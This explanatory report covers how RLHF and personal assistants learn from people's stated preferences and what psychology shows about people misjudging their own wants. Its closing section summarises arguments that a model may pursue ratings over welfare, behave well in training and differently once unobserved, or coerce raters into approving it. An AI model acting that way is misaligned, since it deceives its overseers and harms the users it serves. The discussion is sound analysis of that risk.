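# Training an AI on what people say they want when they are wrong about it

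## What does it mean to train an AI on what people say they want?

People shape much of the behaviour of language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, by picking the better of two answers, rating an answer, or telling the assistant what they want. This works well as long as people know what they want. Psychologists who study how people predict their future feelings have often found that they sometimes don't. A model can then do exactly what someone asked, earn higher and higher scores for it, and leave that person worse off.

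A hypothetical 34-year-old lawyer tells her AI assistant that career success matters more to her than anything else. The assistant, which has access to her calendar and email, keeps her evenings clear for work, turns down weekend invitations and recommends a posting abroad over one near her sister. At 41 she is a partner in her firm, but she is lonely, sleeps badly and is miserable most days. She still gives the assistant five stars because it got her what she said she wanted, and she blames her misery on her age. Researchers have so far tested the steps in a story like this one at a time.

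### Four meanings of "what she wants"

Suppose the firm had offered the lawyer a promotion in Singapore. Her *stated preference*, what she says she wants or values in a comparison, a rating or her own words, is to take it. Her *revealed preference*, what her choices and behaviour suggest she wants, is to stay where she is. Twice in three years a recruiter has offered her a move abroad, and she let the deadline pass both times. Her *experienced well-being* is how her life feels as she lives it, measured at the time. If an app had asked for her mood six times a day, the readings might have peaked in the spring when she worked a four-day week. Her *considered judgement* is what she would say about an outcome after living with it and knowing the relevant facts. It might favour a job in a public defender's office, which would pay less and tire her more than the alternatives, but which she would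 still be glad to have taken.

This report uses considered judgement as its working standard for calling a statement mistaken, though philosophers disagree about whether it deserves that role. By this standard, the lawyer's five-star rating does little to show whether she was mistaken. She has lived with the outcome, but she does not know how much of her loneliness comes from the declined invitations, so her rating is another stated preference rather than a considered judgement.

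We also can't simply infer what the lawyer would say on reflection from how she behaves. Lambert cites two economists on this point in *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choosing something and preferring it are different things, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, the lawyer let the recruiter's deadlines pass, but she may well wish she were someone who would have gone.

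### How comparisons become a reward

The standard way to train a model on stated preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better. Lambert shows several ways to collect these preferences. Anthropic's early research interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, ChatGPT has shown its users two answers side by side, and other products collect only a thumbs up or down. Almost all developers then reduce a graded comparison to one chosen and one rejected answer.

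The rater is often not the person who asked the question. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took prompts from its customers and had 40 raters judge the answers. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), it hired them from platforms such as Upwork and gave them training and detailed written instructions. Such raters never find out how the customer got on with the answer. Their labels are stated preferences about how an answer reads, partly shaped by the instructions.

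Next, developers fit a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater picks A, and r is the number the reward model gives each answer. The sigmoid function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1 by the rule σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e ≈ 2.718. P is σ(z) when z is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, z is zero and the rater is as likely to pick one answer as the other. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater picks A with a probability of about 73%, which rises to about 88% at two points and 95% at three.

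The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. For every recorded comparison, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average penalty.

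The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so the fitted rewards rank answers against each other but don't show whether any of them was good. If two career plans would both make the lawyer miserable, choosing one still raises its reward.

Finally, developers train the language model itself. It produces answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the average, over prompts and answers, of

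r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt and y an answer. The symbol π stands for the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers, and π₀ for a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π gives more weight to answers that were improbable under π₀. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of drifting.

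Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, and training without the penalty tends to produce strange text that scores highly. Training can still overshoot. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that a model's text often keeps changing after its reward has stopped rising. The penalty also doesn't protect against raters who are wrong about what they want, because it ties the model to its own earlier behaviour rather than to anyone's well-being.

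Lambert and colleagues also list the procedure's assumptions: that people have preferences, that someone can measure them, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. The last assumption fails in the lawyer's case. Her approval is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and it stopped tracking her welfare years ago. Measurement is a problem too. The classical argument for summing up a person's wants in one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and it holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One of these, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert says in his lecture that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences change while people are still labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces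 to one.

### Three routes from a statement to a model's behaviour

A person's statement can affect a model by three routes, which differ in whose statements count and in whether anything in the model changes.

With **pooled comparisons**, developers gather judgements from many raters and fit one reward model for everybody. Most RLHF still works this way, according to Wang and colleagues, who object that a shared reward averages over conflicting tastes and favours the majority. If 70 of 100 raters prefer blunt career advice and 30 prefer gentle advice, the best-fitting reward puts blunt advice about 0.85 points ahead for all 100. The lawyer's own opinion hardly affects such a pool, but if a great many raters share her mistake, it becomes part of the reward for every user.

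A developer can fit a reward model to one user by giving it information about that person, so that the same answer can score differently for different people. This information is usually a list of the user's past comparisons, placed in the reward model's input. Wang and colleagues tested whether such models learn the user's tastes from this list. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the list described someone with the opposite tastes, and found that on average 86% of the previously correct predictions did not change. The models were evidently getting their accuracy from other cues, perhaps the topics a user had asked about. *Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes encoding each user's comparisons in a small set of the model's parameters instead, which raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

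The personal reward can also be a written rubric. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines a user's past choices with any criteria the user has stated outright, such as a liking for concise answers. It uses these to write a short description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores candidate answers against the list. During one stage of its training, a second language model grades how well the scoring covers the user's explicit preferences. In preliminary tests, including stated criteria made the scores more accurate.

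"Accurate" in both papers means that the system predicts which answer the user will choose. That is desirable when the user is right about what she wants, but a more accurate personal reward would copy the lawyer's mistake more faithfully. The technology does not yet copy anyone faithfully. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models that scored personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. Those reward models were shared across users, and the paper proposes user-specific ones as a possible next step.

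**Goals in a prompt or memory.** The user writes down what she wants, or the software saves it from an earlier conversation, and the system adds that text to the model's input whenever it seems relevant. This is not training, because the model's parameters don't change. Pooled comparisons and personal rewards count as training if the developer then trains the language model against the score, but a personal reward can also be used only to pick the best of several drafts. A goal in a prompt still depends on training, because it works only if the model has already become good at following instructions, which it learned in large part from pooled comparisons.

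### What products did in 2026

ChatGPT is an everyday example of the prompt-and-memory route. OpenAI says users can write custom instructions about what ChatGPT should know about them and how they like it to respond, and that these apply to every new conversation until the user changes them. According to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

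Personal agents go further by acting on a goal as well as talking about it. OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone, and the dot then keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced the extension to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide on 2 December. It promises that dots "learn what matters to you", and one of its examples is a dot that watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords.

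Meta released a similar agent, Muse, in the same month as the first dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse "proactively helps people meet their goals". According to the full announcement, once a person has shared a goal, Muse helps to draw up a plan and coordinate the person's time and resources, then moves the work forward on its own. It can fill out forms, negotiate, and act on a detail that the person mentioned only once.

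Muse asks for permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase, keeps a record of everything it has done, and forgets things on request. These are sensible protections against an agent doing something its user doesn't want. They help much less when the user's goal is itself mistaken, since the lawyer would have approved declining each invitation.

Companies can also use people's stated goals in training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, and Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used this way. Neither company's announcement mentions a reward model fitted to an individual user. The companies may have such models internally, but the public evidence for such models comes from research papers.

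### Mistakes, lies, slips and changes of mind

A person may misstate what she wants because she is lying rather than mistaken. The lawyer might claim an ambition she doesn't have if her employer could read her conversations with the assistant. She would still know the truth, and might tell it if she were promised confidentiality. That promise wouldn't correct a sincere mistake, because she would already be saying what she believes.

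She may also make random errors, such as reading carelessly or clicking the wrong button. The Bradley–Terry model allows for these by assuming that people choose the better option most of the time, and more reliably when the gap is large. Suppose the lawyer would, on considered judgement, favour a balanced plan over an all-career plan, and she compares plans of the two kinds a hundred times. If she picks the balanced plan 90 times, the fitted reward correctly puts it ahead, by about 2.2 points. If she sincerely believes the career plan is better and picks that one 90 times, the same calculation puts the career plan 2.2 points ahead. A thousand more comparisons would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

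Researchers usually assume that people are "noisy rational", meaning that they choose well apart from random slips. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan (2023), a Berkeley professor who was about to lead safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, called this assumption "completely wrong", if sometimes useful. A tiny error in the assumed link between what people want and what they say can, in an unlucky place, ruin the reward that a system infers. Her more hopeful result was that a better model of how people behave guarantees a better reward under certain conditions, which she thought human behaviour probably comes close to meeting.

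Changing your mind is different from having been wrong about what you wanted. The lawyer might have been right at thirty-four and come to care about other things since. Lambert and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning developed around problems with fixed rewards, while human preferences drift with experience. An old comparison or a saved memory can therefore become outdated even if it was accurate when recorded. Asking again deals with that, and ChatGPT's memory settings let users correct outdated memories. But asking again would not have helped the lawyer in the original story, who would still give the same answer at forty-one. A mistake and a change of mind are harder to tell apart when someone's answer changes after years of living with a choice, because those years may have taught her something about what she wanted all along or changed what she wants.

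## How are people wrong about what they want, and how often?

Psychologists have studied three main ways people get their own wants wrong: they mispredict how an event will make them feel, misreport why they chose something, and describe ideals that poorly predict what they like. The lawyer could be making all three mistakes. She may expect too much happiness from a partnership, believe she chose law for the intellectual challenge when she mostly wanted her father's approval, and describe a perfect job that would suit her no better than several others.

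The experiments on these errors compare what a person says with something easier to collect than considered judgement, usually a later rating of mood or liking. The choice of rating matters a great deal and is the subject of the biggest dispute in the field.

### Predicting how an event will feel

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they would be in general some time afterwards. They then ask people who have lived through the event how happy they are. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports three such studies in Texas, all using a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

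| Event | Average forecast | Average happiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, about two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Preferred candidate loses, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
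| Preferred candidate wins, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The breakup and relationship figures come from 532 psychology students, most of them new to college. The tenure study compared 33 assistant professors, who were still waiting to learn whether they would get a permanent post, with 67 former ones who knew the outcome. For the election study, researchers stopped voters outside a polling station in 1994 and phoned them a month later.

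Most of the large errors were in predictions about bad events. When Gilbert and colleagues combined the three studies, the effect size r (0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum) was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. Single students predicted almost perfectly how happy people in relationships were. These studies therefore don't explain the lawyer's mistake well, because she expected too much from a success. The people most like her are the professors who got tenure. In the first five years, they were 0.66 points less happy than the assistant professors expected to be, a gap that only just reached statistical significance.

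The samples have problems too. Only seven of the professors had lost their tenure bid within the previous five years. The breakup and tenure studies compared some people's predictions with other people's feelings, and those who dread a breakup most may be the ones who avoid one. The election study followed the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 afterward.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons why people overestimate. One of the two most influential is *focalism*, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much everything else will affect us. A football fan who imagines a win thinks about the game and forgets the deadline he will face at work. In one experiment, the error shrank when students first wrote out how they would spend the days after a game.

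The other is *immune neglect*. People are good at explaining away bad news, but they don't notice themselves doing it and so leave it out of their forecasts. The Texans whose candidate lost to George W. Bush rated Bush more highly a month after the election, before he had taken office, and they hadn't expected to. In a laboratory study, students imagined being told by either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians that they had the worst of three personality types. They expected to feel about equally bad either way, even though a program's verdict is easier to dismiss.

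Gilbert and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that people may exaggerate a forecast to motivate themselves. This matters to anyone who takes such statements literally. For example, a student might say that failing algebra will ruin her life so that she stays in and studies. The lawyer's remark that career success matters more than anything could have started as the same kind of exaggeration.

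The clearest example of focalism is a study of where to live. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Californians' and Midwesterners' ratings of their own satisfaction differed by only 0.01 points, but Midwesterners expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californians expected a gap of 0.64 in the same direction. This error is modest, at roughly 0.3 of the standard deviation in individual ratings, which was about two points.

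The students knew the relevant facts. Californians were happier with their climate, by 2.35 points, and both groups predicted a gap at least that large. But they wrongly supposed that the weather does much for people's satisfaction with life as a whole. They also wrongly expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities. The lawyer could similarly know everything about the job in Singapore and still misjudge how her life there would feel. The study is limited, though, because nobody moved. It measured what students believed about people like them elsewhere, not what they would have predicted for themselves if they were about to move.

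### Is the mistake in the answer or in the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers had been asking people to predict one feeling and then scoring their predictions against a different one. Someone who has just imagined Barack Obama winning an election, and then reads "In general, how happy will you feel?", may well think the question is about how she will feel about the win. After the election, the researchers ask her how happy she is these days, without mentioning Obama.

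To test this, they asked 394 students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would be if Obama won. In the days after he won, about half the students rated their general happiness and the others rated their happiness about the result. The researchers measured the errors in Hedges's g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among students who rated their general happiness, supporters of Obama's opponent, John McCain, had overestimated their misery by 1.44, and Obama's supporters had overestimated their joy by 0.48. Among those who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

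A follow-up with 200 students supported the explanation. At least three quarters of those asked the general question said they had understood it to be about the election. In another study, students predicted their mood after getting an exam grade. Some were first asked how they would feel about the grade itself, which made it obvious that the next question was about their overall mood. These students made less extreme predictions. For a better grade than expected, their predicted happiness was 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 8.4 for the other students.

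Students in that exam study also overestimated their grades. Sixty percent expected a grade in the A range, and 18% got one. They were fairly good at predicting how they would feel about a given grade but bad at predicting which grade they would get. A person's stated preference can also be wrong because she has a false belief about the world rather than about herself.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier forecasting studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The average overestimate was 0.55 standard deviations. It was 0.80 for general feelings reported after a delay, 0.37 for feelings about the event reported after a delay, 0.16 for general feelings reported immediately after the event, and practically zero for feelings about the event reported immediately. We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often people are wrong. If forecasts and reports both follow bell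 curves of the same width, an overestimate of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen forecast is more extreme than a randomly chosen report about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). *Impact bias* is their name for overestimating how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings. They accused Levine's team of leaving out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassifying others, and averaging together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. When they recalculated the two categories that mattered most to the dispute, the overestimate rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for feelings about an event measured after a delay, and from zero to 0.50 for those measured immediately afterwards.

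Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that each of these categories held only seven studies, so recoding a few could change the average a lot. They also ran an experiment with 365 people, using a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted how bad they would feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole story reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, not significantly less than the forecast. A separate group watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering and reported 2.93.

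The meta-analysis can't settle much with seven studies in a category, but both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their mood in general. They dispute whether people also misjudge how they will feel when the event is on their mind. General mood and feelings about an event can differ greatly. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their daily moods were the same as before, though they still felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when asked about the attacks.

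The distinction applies to the lawyer. At 41 she may feel as proud of her partnership as she expected to whenever she thinks about it, but she didn't foresee how little of the day she would spend thinking about it. An assistant that asks "How will you feel about making partner?" may therefore get an accurate answer but learn very little about her life.

People's forecasts of their general mood also mostly fail to show who will be happier than whom. This is a separate problem from average bias, because forecasts could be too high for everyone and still rank people correctly. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the correlation between predicted and experienced emotion averaged 0.28. In their own election study, it was 0.30 for general happiness and 0.89 for happiness about the result, but the second figure is inflated because it pools two political camps at opposite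 ends of the scale.

More recently, researchers have moved away from asking whether people are good or bad forecasters. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, a 2024 paper, calls the general claim that people get the intensity of their emotions wrong "too simple", because some studies find overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate forecasts. It also cites an earlier count in which 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles. Researchers who look for mistakes will probably find them more often than they occur in daily life.

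### Explaining a choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to what caused their choices and come up with plausible reasons instead. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. They explained the choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but complained that nobody was continuing its experiments. They offered their own method, *choice blindness*.

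In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to give them the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps as they happened and still had not detected 70% after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the researchers found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's explanations were for real and switched choices.

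The effect extends beyond faces, though it isn't always so strong. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas, chose one, and then unknowingly tasted the other from a double-ended jar while explaining their preference. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly moved three of each participant's questionnaire answers by more than half the length of the scale. When participants reviewed their answers, they corrected 61% of the altered ones. Most assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end, and only eight of the 54 suspected tampering. Even so, 72% let at least one false answer stand.

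Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. Two later papers make that harder to accept. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, made the experimenter seem less reliable, and participants became more likely to report the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they said anything. They conclude that people do detect the switch and hesitate to mention it. The wider pupils show that something registered, but participants may not have been aware of it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

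The original figure of 87% therefore probably overstates how often people miss the swap, but that doesn't make their explanations trustworthy. Participants who noticed the swap and still praised the face they hadn't chosen gave a false explanation to be polite, while those who missed it believed the false explanation they gave. Making it easier to speak up would help only with the polite participants.

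Asking people for reasons can also change what they choose. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues had some students explain how they felt about several posters before choosing one to take home. Weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their poster than students who had simply picked one. When asked for reasons, people may favour the option whose merits are easy to put into words. If so, an assistant that asks its user to justify every preference could get worse information than one that just asks which option she likes.

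### Describing an ideal

People also describe what they want in general terms, as a list of qualities in a partner, a home or a job. Romantic partners are the best-studied case. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable they found various traits, and tested whether they rated a partner more positively when that partner matched their ideals (*A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching*, 2025). The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had their results.

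Across 35 traits, people whose partner matched their stated ideals one standard deviation better rated that partner 0.19 standard deviations more positively. But most people want much the same things, such as kindness and intelligence, so some of this effect reflects how desirable the partner is to people in general. The effect fell to 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for this, and for individual traits it averaged 0.04. So a woman who says intelligence matters enormously to her is barely more drawn to intelligent partners than a woman who says it doesn't. The effects were similar in size for people who had stated their ideals before entering a relationship.

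Eastwick and colleagues also compared how much people said a trait mattered with how strongly it correlated with their evaluations. Both sexes underestimated how much attractiveness mattered, women more than men. Men underestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, while women overestimated it.

People's stated preferences still seem to play some part in which partners they choose. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, a study of 14,487 people, found that people who are more desirable as partners set higher standards and choose partners who better match their preferences. But the influence of stated preferences seems to depend heavily on whether people have met the person they are judging. *A Critical Review of the Literature*, a 2023 review of research on long-term partner selection, discusses findings that stated preferences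 predict interest in hypothetical partners, such as those shown in photographs, but not in potential partners whom people meet face to face.

This should worry anyone who collects preferences from text. A rater comparing two written career plans is much like someone reading dating profiles. Her choice may closely follow her stated ideals because the plans are described in the same sort of words, but it may be a weaker guide to how she would like the job. Psychologists would need to test jobs and apartments separately, since people's requirements for a home include things like rent, which they can check before they move in.

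### Choosing something other than happiness

Most of these studies count it as an error when someone ends up less happy than she predicted, but that doesn't show she chose wrongly. In a 2012 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which they expected to make them happier. The two answers usually agreed. When they differed, people were often giving weight to other things, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or their family's happiness.

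So someone can forecast her feelings perfectly and still choose the option that will make her less happy, as the lawyer might if she went to work for the public defender. The forecasting studies are evidence of mistaken wants only to the extent that people choose things because of how they expect to feel. The studies bear directly on the lawyer's case if she wants the partnership because she expects it to make her happy, but not if she wants it for its own sake.

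### When to believe people

The evidence gives no single error rate for statements about one's own wants. It does give some idea of which statements deserve more trust.

People are usually right about whether they will like something at all. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a 2020 paper on predicting the pleasure of eating, notes that people can usually tell whether sushi will please or disgust them. They also predict reasonably well when the feeling comes quickly and it is obvious what the feeling is about, although Wilson and Gilbert dispute how well. The lawyer's assistant can safely believe her when she says she hates meetings before nine or prefers the aisle seat, because she has experienced both dozens of times and knew within minutes each time how she felt.

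Knowing someone who has lived with a condition also helps people predict what it is like. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that 43% of those moods were bad and 32% good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good. This fits the idea that people learn what they value partly by trying things. But according to *Time heals all wounds?*, a 2023 paper, people go on overestimating how strongly they will feel even after similar experiences turned out milder than they had predicted, apparently because extreme cases come to mind most easily.

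People's predictions are least reliable about how a big, unfamiliar change will affect their everyday mood, because they have had little chance to compare earlier predictions with results. How far ahead they are predicting seems to matter less by itself. The assistant professors accurately predicted how they would feel in the second five years after a tenure decision, because they expected its effects to have worn off by then, but they were wrong about the first five.

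There is less direct evidence that people are unreliable about what they want when their identity or other people's approval is at stake. Marchant and colleagues showed that people keep quiet about a mismatch when the person in front of them seems competent, and the gaps Eastwick and colleagues found over attractiveness could come from people describing the preferences they think they ought to have. Neither study tested this idea on ambitions or ways of life. Still, a young lawyer at a firm where everyone is competing for partnership might plausibly say, if asked, that her career matters most to her, and believe it.

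## How does a mistaken statement become a goal that harms the person who made it?

A mistaken statement can do harm even when every part of a model works as its developers intended. The lawyer's life has too many parts to put into numbers, so an invented person with only two things to balance makes a clearer example.

### Ana's forty hours

Ana has 40 free hours a week, which she divides between building up her business (w hours) and seeing her friends (f hours). She tells her assistant that the business matters far more to her. As a formula, her stated preference is

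S = 0.9√w + 0.1√f

The square roots mean that each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before. Her considered judgement is

V = 0.3√w + 0.7√f

Ana is right that both things matter and that more of each is better. She is wrong only about the weights.

| Hours of work | Stated preference (S) | Considered judgement (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.89 | 4.74 |
| 6.2 | 2.82 | 4.82 |
| 12.2 | 3.67 | 4.74 |
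| 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 30 | 5.25 | 3.86 |
| 39.5 | 5.73 | 2.38 |

An assistant that maximises S gives Ana 39.5 hours of work and half an hour with her friends. Compared with an equal split, S rises from 4.47 to 5.73 while V falls from 4.47 to 2.38. Her highest possible V is 4.82, with 6.2 hours of work.

If Ana starts at two hours of work, S and V rise together at first, so an observer would conclude that the assistant is good for her. After 6.2 hours, S keeps rising but V falls, slowly at first and much faster near the end. V is back to its starting level at 12.2 hours, and the move from 30 hours to 39.5 lowers it by 1.48 points while raising S by only 0.48. If Ana already splits her time equally, even the first hour that the assistant moves from friends to work makes her worse off.

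Maximising also exaggerates the mistake. With weights a and b, the best split divides the hours in the ratio a² to b², so Ana's stated weights of 9 to 1 become a timetable of 81 to 1. A smaller mistake does far less damage. If she had stated weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the assistant would have given her 12.3 hours of work and a V of 4.74, within 2% of the best. Many of the forecasting errors psychologists have measured are moderate, so a case as bad as Ana's requires either an unusually large mistake or a situation that magnifies a small one.

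### Why more comparisons don't help

Suppose the developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a personal reward to Ana's comparisons, instead of using the weights she states. She compares a plan with 30 hours of work to one with 10. By her stated weights, the longer plan is 1.85 points better, so she picks it 86% of the time. By her considered judgement, it is 0.93 points worse, and she would pick it only 28% of the time.

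As with the lawyer, collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The standard error falls from 0.29 points after 100 comparisons to 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate stays about 2.78 points from the right answer. If Ana compares enough different plans, the developer will recover the weights 0.9 and 0.1 almost exactly.

Neural networks often cope well with wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose Ana answers according to her considered judgement but hits the wrong button one time in five. She then picks the 10-hour plan 63% of the time instead of 72%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.93 points to 0.53. The right plan still scores higher, because the slips go both ways and shrink the gap without reversing it. But Ana's sincere mistake pushes every comparison of these two plans in the same direction.

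Pooling answers from many raters cancels most of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated, but not if the raters share Ana's mistake. Raters who share it don't even have to be a majority to change the result. When some raters answer as Ana does and the rest answer by her considered judgement, the pooled reward puts the 30-hour plan ahead once 37% of all raters are like Ana. This is because her preference is stronger than the other raters', which makes her answers more consistent. If the mistaken raters were less sure than the others, they would have to make up more than half of the group.

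Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, included this problem in a list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers must therefore predict the errors too, so it will give high scores to whatever fools people.

### Knowing what makes Ana happy

Yudkowsky's claim puzzled the writer Eli Tyre, who asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth to explain it. In their dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Tyre accepts that a reward fitted to human ratings will be slightly wrong in a predictable direction, but asks why that should be catastrophic when it might be only somewhat harmful.

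Wentworth answers that a small error is fine as long as it is small everywhere. In Ana's case, if S were never more than 0.1 away from V, the plan that maximises S would be at most 0.2 worse for her than the best plan, because S could be at most 0.1 too high for the chosen plan and at most 0.1 too low for the best one. In fact, S and V agree at an equal split but are 3.35 apart at the plan that maximises S. A developer who compared them only between 18 and 22 hours of work would find a gap of at most 0.27 and might well approve the reward.

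Wentworth thinks ratings are often "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want. The forecasting research doesn't support such a strong claim about ordinary statements. But he is mainly worried about unfamiliar situations that a powerful AI could bring about, and there are no studies of these.

Wentworth distinguishes what a model understands from what it pursues, so a capable model that has read many accounts of lonely, overworked people may still not correct Ana's mistake. He expects a model to form something close to the human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, because the concept is useful for making sense of the world. But training rewards high scores from raters. Whenever the highest-rated advice would not make the person happy, a model that pursues ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness. Ana's assistant could correctly predict that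 she will be lonely within a year and still recommend the 39.5 hours, because advice like that gets five stars.

In Wentworth's extreme example, a much more powerful AI that cared only about its ratings might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objects that developers would punish such behaviour in training. Wentworth answers that an AI that understood its own training could behave well in a simulation, where the real raters would mark down bad behaviour, and act differently once it could reach them. Ana's assistant could harm her just by giving advice that she likes.

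According to Wentworth, the researcher Alex Turner holds a more hopeful view, that training might happen to make a model aim for happiness, as intended, rather than for high ratings. Tyre suggests this could happen because early in training, before a model has a detailed picture of how people rate it, it may acquire simple aims such as not hurting anyone, and then keep them. Wentworth concedes that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, since it covers only what happens if an AI does optimise hard for ratings. A commenter on the dialogue thought the two camps were imagining different kinds of AI. Turner's view seemed sensible to the commenter for systems trained roughly like ChatGPT, but much less so for systems that search harder for new ways to score well.

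Neither side offers experimental evidence. The hopeful view seems most plausible where ratings and welfare nearly always agree, because a model that pursues welfare then scores almost as well as one that pursues ratings, so training changes it little. It is much less plausible for Ana's answers. Between 6.2 and 39.5 hours of work, her stated preference and her considered judgement disagree about every pair of plans, so each typical answer would push the model away from the intended concept. The model would probably serve her better if most of its training came from people who were right about what they want.

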